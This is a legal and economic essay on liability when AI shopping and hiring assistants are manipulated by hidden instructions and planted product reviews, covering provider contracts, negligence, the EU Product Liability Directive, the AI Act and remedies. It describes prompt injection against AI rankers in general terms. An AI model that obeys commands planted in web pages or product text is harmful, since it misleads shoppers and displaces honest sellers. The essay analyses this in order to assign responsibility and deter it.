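Employers and shops seldom build the language model inside their ranker, so someone who has lost a sale or an interview may ask whether the company that built it should pay. Sometimes that company also runs the ranker, as Google does with AI Overviews and OpenAI with ChatGPT. A claimant can then sue the company as an operator without having to show whether the search or the model failed. A manufacturer that sends its product data to ChatGPT may also have a contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limit the company's total liability to $1,000, less than the purifier manufacturer loses in two days.

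The purifier shop, by contrast, licenses its model from a separate provider. The shop's search selected the pages and reviews that the model received, and the provider trained the model that accepted their claims or followed instructions in them. The provider may have more money than the shop, but it is much harder to sue successfully.

### What the provider promises the shop

The shop has the most direct claim because it has a contract with the provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, don't mention hidden instructions. Anthropic supplies its models "as is", doesn't promise that their output is accurate, and leaves the shop to judge whether the output suits its purpose. The shop must also tell its users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them.

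The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made customers solely responsible for how they used the output. It also disclaimed liability for third-party content and any security failures it causes, which comes close to describing a hidden instruction on a planted page. But OpenAI promised that its service would broadly match its documentation. If OpenAI had documented that a model ignores commands in web pages, a shop could have sued when the model followed one.

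Even a shop that proves a breach can't recover much. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the shop paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. OpenAI's January 2026 agreement has the same limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. If the shop's assistant handles only the 100,000 purifier questions a month, at 3 cents each, the shop pays €36,000 a year. Buyers of the manipulated purifier lose €60,000 a month, so refunding them would exceed the limit in less than three weeks. The provider could also argue that refunds are an indirect loss, for which it owes nothing.

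The limits are even lower for trial versions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less, and Google Cloud's *Service Terms* cap it at $25,000. A shop that uses a preview model in a live assistant therefore carries almost all the risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend customers only against certain outside claims about intellectual property, so a manufacturer's suit over a false ozone claim would not be covered. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw this protection for a model's output if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features.

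If the manufacturer sued Anthropic, the shop might even have to pay Anthropic's legal costs, with no cap. Anthropic's customers must defend it against third-party claims related to their inputs, and the planted pages that the shop's search passed to the model are arguably inputs. The shop could reply that this duty doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

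Shoppers and displaced rivals never signed these contracts, so they normally can't enforce them, and the caps don't bind them. If the manufacturer has a claim outside the contract, it can sue the provider for its whole loss.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

To win a negligence claim, the manufacturer would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

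A provider controls how it trains the model to treat commands in outside text, what it tells customers about remaining weaknesses, and how quickly it fixes the ones people report. It usually doesn't choose which pages the shop retrieves or who may edit the product descriptions, and it can't make the shop install a filter. But if the shop uses the provider's web-search tool, the provider helps select the pages, so it has a much weaker argument that they were outside its control.

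The models that Chen and colleagues tested almost always ignored hidden instructions in web pages, so a provider whose model often obeys them has fallen behind its competitors. A provider would also look careless if it left a reported weakness unfixed for months. It has a better excuse when planted articles fool its model, because no known defence reliably catches believable ones.

Most claims would fail before a court weighed any of this, because the claimant would have lost money without suffering injury or property damage. Many countries compensate such purely financial losses in negligence only in special situations. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more melts it could have processed during the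 outage.

California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge leak had forced thousands of residents to leave, and local businesses that lost customers could not recover their lost income. The purifier manufacturer is in much the same position. German negligence law protects interests such as health and property, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. French law has no general bar on recovering such loss, but the loss must be certain and result directly from the fault.

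Judges worry that a single mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. The worry is realistic here because a weakness in a widely used model could shift sales among thousands of sellers. Australia's High Court was more generous in *Perre v Apand* (1999), where a company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm. The court allowed nearby growers to recover their losses after they were shut out of the Western Australian market, even though their own potatoes were healthy. But the company could have identified those growers, who were a small group, whereas a model provider can't list the sellers its model might displace.

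English law also makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on a statement for which the speaker has accepted responsibility. This does not help a displaced rival, which did not rely on any statement. A shopper relied on the shop's assistant, perhaps without knowing who built the model. The provider can also argue that it required the shop to warn users. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the case that established the exception, the claimants lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

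### The revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), number 2024/2853, on defective products replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The new rules won't cover many models now in use at first, but providers replace their models often.

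The directive treats software as a product, whether a shop installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The shop would probably count as the manufacturer of its assistant, and the model as a component. An injured person can sue both the shop and the model provider, and each is liable for the full damage. If the provider is outside the EU, the person can also sue its EU importer or authorised representative.

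A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The provider could use this defence if a shop mixed suppliers' text with its own instructions to the assistant. The directive also exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a shop builds its assistant on a model that is exempt in this way, only the shop is liable for the model's defects.

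A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, so a model could be defective if a stranger can use hidden text to take over an assistant built on it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe. A claimant needs more than evidence that a competitor's model resisted the same attack, because the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect.

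The manipulator's involvement doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the victim. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The provider can plead that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but researchers have been publishing attacks with hidden instructions for years. The lack of a complete cure doesn't support this defence, which is about whether the defect could be discovered. A stronger argument is that the public can't expect perfect resistance to such attacks.

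The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant material, such as the results of its attack tests, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works to show this difficulty.

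### Why a dangerous purifier differs from an overpriced one

These advantages do little to help most victims of a manipulated ranking, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Result of the manipulation | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A buyer gets a purifier worth €30 less than the alternative | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The displaced manufacturer loses €20,000 a month | No, and a company can't claim anyway |
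| An applicant loses an interview | No, because discrimination and lost income alone don't count |
| The purifier gives off ozone and makes a buyer ill | Yes, if a defect in the assistant caused the illness |
| The purifier catches fire and destroys furniture | Yes, on the same condition, unless the furniture was only for work |
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant delete family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |

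Suppose the same hidden instruction could put either of two purifiers first. One is overpriced by €30, and 2,000 people buy it in a month, losing €60,000 in total. The other has faulty wiring that starts a fire and destroys furniture worth €40,000. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but only the owner of the furniture could have a claim under the directive, even though the overpriced purifier causes the larger financial loss.

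Even the fire victim would have trouble proving causation. The provider would argue that the wiring caused the fire and the recommendation led only to the purchase. A court can presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect, but a fire isn't typical of the damage caused by a model that obeys hidden text. The victim would normally sue the purifier's manufacturer instead, and would need to sue the provider only if the manufacturer had disappeared or couldn't pay.

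The provider can also object that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU Court of Justice held under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

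A provider could compare its model's answer to the horseradish column. The claimant could reply that the newspaper worked as intended and merely contained an error, whereas software that follows a stranger's command has malfunctioned. That reply is convincing if the model followed hidden instructions, but much weaker if it accurately repeated a planted article, because the fault then lies in the information. No court appears to have decided either kind of case.

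### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have given displaced sellers limited help, because it left each country to decide which kinds of loss to compensate. Rejected job applicants would have benefited more, since the disclosure rule covered hiring tools.

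Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires them to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. A provider that knows its model often follows instructions in web pages should arguably disclose this. For hiring tools and other high-risk systems, Article 25 will also require a written agreement on the information and technical access that the vendor needs from its suppliers.

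Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attacks and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers lists "harmful manipulation" among those risks, but uses the term to mean manipulating people with models. A provider could therefore follow the code closely and still pay little attention to outsiders rigging its model's shopping answers.

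The shop can complain to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can fine the provider, but the AI Act gives neither the shop nor the manufacturer a right to compensation. In Germany, the shop could argue that Article 53 of the Act is a law meant to protect companies like itself, which would let it claim financial losses. The manufacturer would struggle to argue this, because the information that Article 53 requires providers to supply is not intended for the shop's suppliers.

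### Product liability for AI outside the EU

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims for harm caused by them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold.

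The proposed federal bill would make the model provider the main target of claims. A company that deploys the AI could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. The deploying company could still be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes. State laws would still apply unless they conflict with the federal law, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

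The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective and was last updated in June, lists only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Ordinary US product liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so a new law would help shoppers and rivals only if it covered such losses.

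American courts have begun to apply existing product liability law to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. A Florida federal court let her claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. It also let her pursue Google as an alleged component maker. Her claim against Google is the closest parallel to a claim against the purifier shop's model provider. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. The case also involved a death, which product liability law has always covered.

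Chinese law may be less favourable to claimants. In a case reported in January 2026, a user sued over a chatbot that had given wrong information about a university and offered 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault, and the user lost.

### Should model providers be liable?

The best argument for making providers liable is that one fix can protect every operator. Suppose 500 shops license the same model and each must spend €10,000 a year on a filter against hidden instructions. Together they would spend €5 million a year, while the provider might train the weakness out of the model for €1 million. The provider also knows more about the model than any shop does, and its standard contract leaves it with little financial reason to act. Shops can switch to a safer model, but many can't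 test models well enough to know which is safer.

The best argument against holding providers liable is that they don't see how shops use their models. Anthropic's service terms say that the technology it supplies to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs there, except for models it designates for safety reviews. Even a provider that can read the inputs may not recognise manipulation. A shop may tell its own assistant to favour a certain brand, which can be lawful if the shop labels any paid placement. If the shop puts that instruction in the same block of text as a seller's product description, the provider can't tell which instructions the shop wanted the model to follow.

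This objection is strongest for planted articles. A provider doesn't know which purifier tests took place, and training its model to distrust product reviews could harm honest sellers in every shop that uses it. The objection is weaker for hidden instructions if the shop has clearly marked the seller's text as outside material. The model can then ignore any command in that text, which requires no knowledge of purifiers. Holding the provider liable would be reasonable if it knew its model followed such commands and neither fixed the weakness nor warned the shop. But the displaced manufacturer would still recover nothing from the provider in most negligence cases unless the law on purely financial loss also changed.

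## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

Even a careless shop can point out that the agency invented the purifier tests and planted the pages. Courts therefore have to decide whether the agency's deliberate wrong frees the shop from liability. If it doesn't, they have to divide the loss, and the division matters most when nobody can find the agency.

### Does the manipulator's wrong free the operator?

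Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute (ALI), someone else's act, even a crime, doesn't free a careless person from liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the person's conduct careless. For example, a watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the watchman's job is to guard against burglary. California's Supreme Court relied on the rule in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971) to let a crash victim sue a bar owner who had kept serving a drunk driver. The state legislature later reversed the result for alcohol, but a 1977 appeals ruling excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, applied the same reasoning to negligence in general.

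A shop installs a filter because outsiders plant deceptive text. If it carelessly goes without one, it can't use the agency's planted text as an excuse, because the risk of such text is what made the omission careless.

German unfair-competition law reaches a similar result through a duty to control risks. *Lauterkeitsrechtliche Internetangebotssperren* (Hofmann, 2020) traces this duty to a 2007 judgment about eBay. If a business creates a serious risk that others will harm interests protected by competition law, it must limit that risk as far as is possible and reasonable. Depending on the interests at stake, it may have to check content after a complaint, monitor its service or intervene.

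Both systems have limits. In *Zum Umfang der einem Verantwortlichen eines Verkehrsunfalles zuzurechnenden Schäden* (1972), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that a person responsible for a crash that blocks a road is not usually liable if impatient drivers go around it and damage the cycle path and footpath. The rules against careless driving exist to prevent collisions, not to stop other people from driving on footpaths. Hofmann also cites a 2008 Frankfurt ruling that the difficulty of pursuing a wrongdoer doesn't by itself justify holding an internet access provider responsible. The shop is in a weaker position than an access provider because its assistant selects and recommends the purifier.

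These rules remove an excuse, but the buyer or rival still needs a law that covers purely financial loss to have a claim. Even then, they can recover only the part of the loss that the missing precaution would have prevented.

### Who pays when the manipulator is missing

Suppose the shop carelessly failed to use a filter that would have halved the buyers' loss of €60,000 a month. The manipulating seller and its agency caused the whole loss, but the shop caused only €30,000 of it. A court can usually hold all three jointly and severally liable for that €30,000, so the buyers can demand the full amount from any of them but can collect it only once. Meier (2012), in *Solidary Obligations*, finds such liability in all European legal systems. In Germany, section 421 of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee*, lets the creditor choose whom to pursue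 and for how much.

Whoever pays more than its share can then seek contribution from the others. Suppose the shop has paid the full €30,000 and a court assigns 80% of the fault to the manipulators and 20% to the shop. The shop's share is €6,000. The manipulators owe it the remaining €24,000, but it can collect that only if it finds a manipulator who can pay.

| | Manipulators can pay | Manipulators missing, joint liability | Manipulators missing, each pays only its share |
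|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulators pay** | €54,000 | €0 | €0 |
| **Shop pays** | €6,000 | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| **Buyers bear** | €0 | €30,000 | €54,000 |

These figures treat the buyers as a group because nobody can tell which of them the filter would have protected. In Germany, the shop might pay nothing in the end if the manipulators have money, because courts there often make a deliberate wrongdoer bear the whole loss when the other was only careless.

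Some US states have replaced joint liability with separate shares. Utah is one of them, and in a 2015 case about a company's careless hiring and supervision, its Supreme Court held that juries must also assign a share to deliberate wrongdoers. According to Law.co, a dissenting judge was concerned that this could undermine duties to protect people from deliberate wrongs. The concern is justified, because the worse the manipulator's conduct, the smaller the careless shop's share, even though the shop had a duty to guard against that conduct.

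ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, written after nearly every state had begun to compare the parties' fault, has a better solution. Under section 14 of its volume on apportionment, anyone who fails to protect a victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is also liable for the deliberate wrongdoer's share. In California, by contrast, a 1986 ballot measure limits defendants in injury and property cases to their own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, but doesn't limit joint liability for financial loss, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*.

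The shop will also want the model provider to contribute. It can normally claim contribution only if the provider is liable to the buyers for the same loss, and providers usually aren't liable to buyers for purely financial loss. In that case, the shop can claim only under its contract with the provider, which sets a low cap on damages.

When a defective assistant causes physical harm, the European Union's Product Liability Directive makes the shop and the provider each liable for the full damage. The company that pays can then claim against the other, unless the provider is a small business and the shop has agreed by contract to waive that right.

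The directive also has a rule for missing defendants that lawmakers could copy. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to a marketplace that gives consumers the impression that it supplies the product itself. A similar rule for bought reviews would give shops a reason to verify their sellers' identities. It would help less with articles on other websites, because the shop can't identify their authors.

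### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether the shop was careless at all depends on what it should have done. The best-known test comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a New York case. After a tug's crew adjusted a barge's mooring lines, the barge broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed that it was leaking, and nearby tugs could have kept it afloat.

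Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is liable for omitting adequate precautions if their burden *B* is less than *PL*, where *P* is the probability that the barge breaks away and *L* is the loss if it does. He held that the barge should have had an attendant during working hours, so its owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking and could recover a third from each of the two companies responsible for the tug. A purifier manufacturer that knows of planted pages but waits months to complain could similarly lose part of its claim.

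In the purifier example, *PL* is the buyers' expected loss of €60,000 a month. A filter that costs the shop €15,000 a month and halves the loss saves €30,000, so omitting it is careless. The filter's false alarms also count as a burden. If wrongly hiding honest products cost shoppers and sellers €10,000 a month, the filter would still be worth using, but at €20,000 it would not.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use. Economists compare the cost of each additional precaution with the additional loss it prevents. Suppose the shop could also hire reviewers for €20,000 a month, who would halve the remaining loss, saving another €15,000. The reviewers would cost more than they save, so the shop isn't careless if it uses only the filter, even though the filter and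 the reviewers together would cost €35,000 and save €45,000.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the manipulating seller earns €45 on each machine, the net harm to society is only about €10,000 a month, because much of the buyers' loss is the seller's gain. The filter would then prevent €5,000 of harm but cost €15,000. A court should reject that calculation, since it would excuse shops from guarding against the most profitable deceptions.

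### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" need not be the person most to blame. The agency could avoid the whole loss at no cost by not lying, but liability does little to stop an agency that expects to escape it. Buyers are poorly placed to avoid the loss because they would have to test purifiers themselves, which leaves the shop and the model provider.

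Suppose 50 shops like this one use the same model, and a one-off fix costing €200,000 would cut each shop's losses by 10%. The fix would save 50 × €6,000 = €300,000 in the first month, so the provider should make it. No single shop would pay for it, because saving €200,000 at €6,000 a month would take almost three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. If all 50 contributed €4,000, each would save more than that within a month. But each would prefer to let the others pay, and they may not know who the provider's other customers are.

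Nor can the provider easily recover the cost through higher prices, since many shops can't tell whether a model has become safer.

The two precautions also affect each other's value. Once every shop has installed the filter, the remaining loss is €30,000 per shop, and the provider's fix saves €150,000 a month instead of €300,000. The fix still pays for itself in about six weeks. A court that looked for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the shop, because its filter prevents far more of the loss. The provider would then have no reason to make the fix, even though it is also worth its cost.

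### Five possible liability rules

The following figures are for one shop in one month. They assume that the manipulators are missing, that every buyer with a claim is paid, and that shops and providers take the precautions that save them money.

| Rule | Shop's cost | Buyers' uncompensated loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manipulator is liable | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| The operator is liable if negligent | €15,000 | €30,000 | €45,000 |
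| The operator is strictly liable | €45,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| The operator is liable unless it proves diligence | €15,000 plus record-keeping | €30,000 | €45,000 plus record-keeping |
| Operator and provider are both liable if negligent | €15,000 | €27,000 | €42,000 plus the one-off fix |

Making only the manipulator liable is the fairest rule in principle, but it works badly if most manipulators are not caught. If claimants catch one in ten, a seller that gains €40,000 a month expects to pay the buyers only €6,000. To deter the seller, a court would have to order it to pay more than €400,000 for each month of manipulation, which few small sellers could afford.

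In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions under which the law should instead enlist a third party that can block the wrongdoing. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably and detect it at reasonable cost. Ordinary penalties clearly fail in the shop's case. The shop also largely lacks enough reason of its own to act, because it earns a similar commission whichever purifier it sells, though it may lose shoppers' trust. A filter can stop crude instructions reliably and detect them at reasonable cost, but nothing yet does this for believable articles. Kraakman's conditions therefore support holding shops liable for some kinds of manipulation but not all.

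The economist Steven Shavell compared the two main forms of liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The shop installs the filter under either one, because the filter costs €15,000 and reduces what the shop owes by €30,000, from €30,000 to nothing under negligence and from €60,000 to €30,000 under strict liability. But the form of liability affects how often the shop recommends purifiers. Under negligence, a shop with a filter can ignore the remaining €30,000 of losses, so it may recommend them more often than it should. A strictly liable shop has to pay for those losses, so it also has to consider whether the recommendations are worth them.

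Suppose naming a best purifier earns the shop €25,000 a month before these costs. A strictly liable shop would stop naming one, because it would pay €45,000. That is the right result only if honest recommendations give shoppers less than €20,000 a month in saved time and better choices. If they give more, strict liability removes a useful service, because the shop pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit.

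Strict liability also spares a court from estimating what a filter costs or how well it works, and it gives the shop a reason to develop better defences than the ones a judge knows about. But the shop would pay even for lies that no available defence can detect, and would probably pass the cost on to honest sellers and shoppers.

A negligence rule gives shops a financial reason to install a filter only if enough buyers claim. A shop without a filter would owe €30,000, but if it expects to pay less than half of that, omitting the filter is cheaper. Few people sue over €30, so the rule depends on group claims and regulators.

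The fourth rule is a safe harbour, which protects an operator that can prove it took proper care. EU data protection law already works roughly this way. *Cybercrime* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) concerns criminals who broke into the Bulgarian tax agency's computers and published data about millions of people. The court held that the break-in alone didn't prove that the agency's safeguards were inadequate. But the agency had to prove that they were appropriate, and might have to compensate people for the criminals' acts unless it showed that it was in no way responsible.

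German cases suggest what an operator might have to prove. In a 2007 judgment against an auction site, summarised in WILMap's *Internetversteigerung II, I ZR 35/04*, the Federal Court of Justice considered it reasonable to use software to flag suspicious offers and have employees review them. In 2015 it ruled for the travel site HolidayCheck after a user falsely claimed that a Berlin hostel had bedbugs. According to Noerr's *Review platforms*, the court held that checking the truth of every rating in advance would be disproportionate, and that duties must not endanger the site's business model.

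Taking the business model into account favors operators more than Hand's formula does. If a service can make money only by leaving out a €15,000 filter that would save its customers €30,000, the formula gives no reason to protect it.

It makes sense to place the burden of proof on the operator, which holds the logs, test results and complaints. Two White & Case lawyers advise AI companies in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) to keep records of prompts, outputs and moderation, since these can show good faith. But a safe harbour could become a checklist. A shop could keep excellent records of a filter that manipulators learned to evade a year ago, so it should have to show recent tests on its own answers.

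On balance, the best rule combines the last two. The operator should pay for preventable losses unless it proves it took reasonable care, and the provider should share liability for weaknesses it knew about and neither fixed nor disclosed. This would leave buyers with some losses when the manipulator cannot be found. Strict liability would spare them those losses, but shops might then withdraw useful recommendations.

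### Would liable operators drop small sellers?

A shop that faces liability may recommend only famous brands. Suppose a new purifier maker brings the shop €200 a month in commission, and the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that the maker's reviews and tests are fake. If a fake would cost buyers €60,000, a strictly liable shop faces an expected cost of €600 a month and drops the maker. It keeps an established brand with a 0.1% risk, where the expected cost is €60 a month. Under negligence or a safe harbour, a shop that can satisfy its duty with a €50 check keeps both brands.

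No study appears to have measured this effect in AI rankings, and experience with other kinds of online liability is mixed. In March 2018, Craigslist closed its US personal ads within days of Congress passing a law that increased websites' liability for sex trafficking. Craigslist said it couldn't take the risk, and honest users lost the service along with the criminals. The comparison is extreme because that law carried criminal penalties.

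California appeals courts ruled in 2020 and 2021 that Amazon could be liable for defective goods from outside sellers. In 2021, Amazon began paying some injury claims itself and tightened its requirement that sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales carry liability insurance. Smaller sellers were exempt. The timing doesn't prove that the rulings caused these changes, but the changes show that a marketplace can respond to liability without excluding newcomers.

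Small sellers also suffer when operators do nothing, as Podqi's test of scam sites showed. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid strict liability and to let new sellers prove their claims cheaply, for example with a laboratory report or reviews tied to orders, but a weak reason to let operators ignore manipulation.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

Any order against the shop should address the ranking first, because buyers lose another €60,000 each month. *The New German Act Against Unfair Competition* lists orders to stop, damages and the surrender of unlawful profits as the main remedies under German law. Other systems add refunds and fines, and each remedy deals with a different part of the harm.

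| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the ranking | Future losses of shoppers and rivals | Everything that has already happened |
| Notice to buyers | Ignorance of the deception and of possible claims | The money, unless buyers act |
| Refunds or price reductions | The buyers' €30 each | The rivals' lost sales |
| Damages to rivals | Sales that a rival can prove it lost | Rivals that can't afford to sue |
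| Surrender of profits | The manipulator's gain | Losses larger than that gain |
| Fines | The incentive to do it again | All private losses |

A shop with order records can notify buyers at little cost. It can write to the 2,000 people who bought the purifier in a month, explain that the comparison tests were invented and offer a remedy. Buyers who like the machine might prefer €30 back, while others would rather return it. If the purifier costs €150, price reductions for everyone would total €60,000 and full refunds €300,000, so a court that orders full refunds should expect the buyers to return the machines.

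Surrender of profits works well against the manipulating seller, which gains €40,000 a month. In Germany, the seller can deduct what it has already paid victims for the violation, so it does not pay the same money twice. The remedy is nearly useless against the shop. Most of the 2,000 buyers would otherwise have bought another purifier there, so the manipulation earned the shop little or no extra commission. The shop instead gained €15,000 a month by not installing a filter. A fine can remove that gain, but it has to account for the chance that the shop is not caught. If the regulator catches one such shop in four, the fine must exceed €60,000 for each month without the filter.

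None of these remedies gives back the 20,000 first places that the displaced manufacturer lost each month. The shop could try to restore them by naming the manufacturer's purifier first in 50% of answers instead of 30% until it had made up the loss. But this would take first places from other makers, some of which the manipulation had also harmed, and would again give new shoppers a distorted recommendation.

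Advertising is a better substitute because shoppers can recognise it as advertising. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a US appeals court upheld an order requiring the maker of Listerine to state in roughly its next $10 million of advertising that the mouthwash did not prevent colds or sore throats. A court could make the purifier seller publish a correction where shoppers will see it, or the shop could give the manufacturer free, clearly labelled advertisements. At €1 for each first place, these advertisements would be worth €20,000 for every month of manipulation.

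A rival can sometimes recover the cost of regaining the public's attention. Big O, a small American tyre company, was selling a tyre called "Big Foot" when Goodyear launched a national campaign under almost the same name. In 1977 the Tenth Circuit awarded Big O $678,302 for corrective advertising, calculated as a fraction of what Goodyear had spent. That trademark award compensated Big O for confusion about its own brand, so the manufacturer would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to shoppers who never saw its name. It also couldn't recover both the sales it lost and the full cost of advertising to replace them.

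Rejected job applicants have a better chance of recovering the attention they lost. If an employer discovers the hidden text before hiring anyone, it can remove the text, rank the résumés again and interview the applicants it missed. Once someone has accepted the job, an interview helps the rejected applicants only if the employer has another vacancy.
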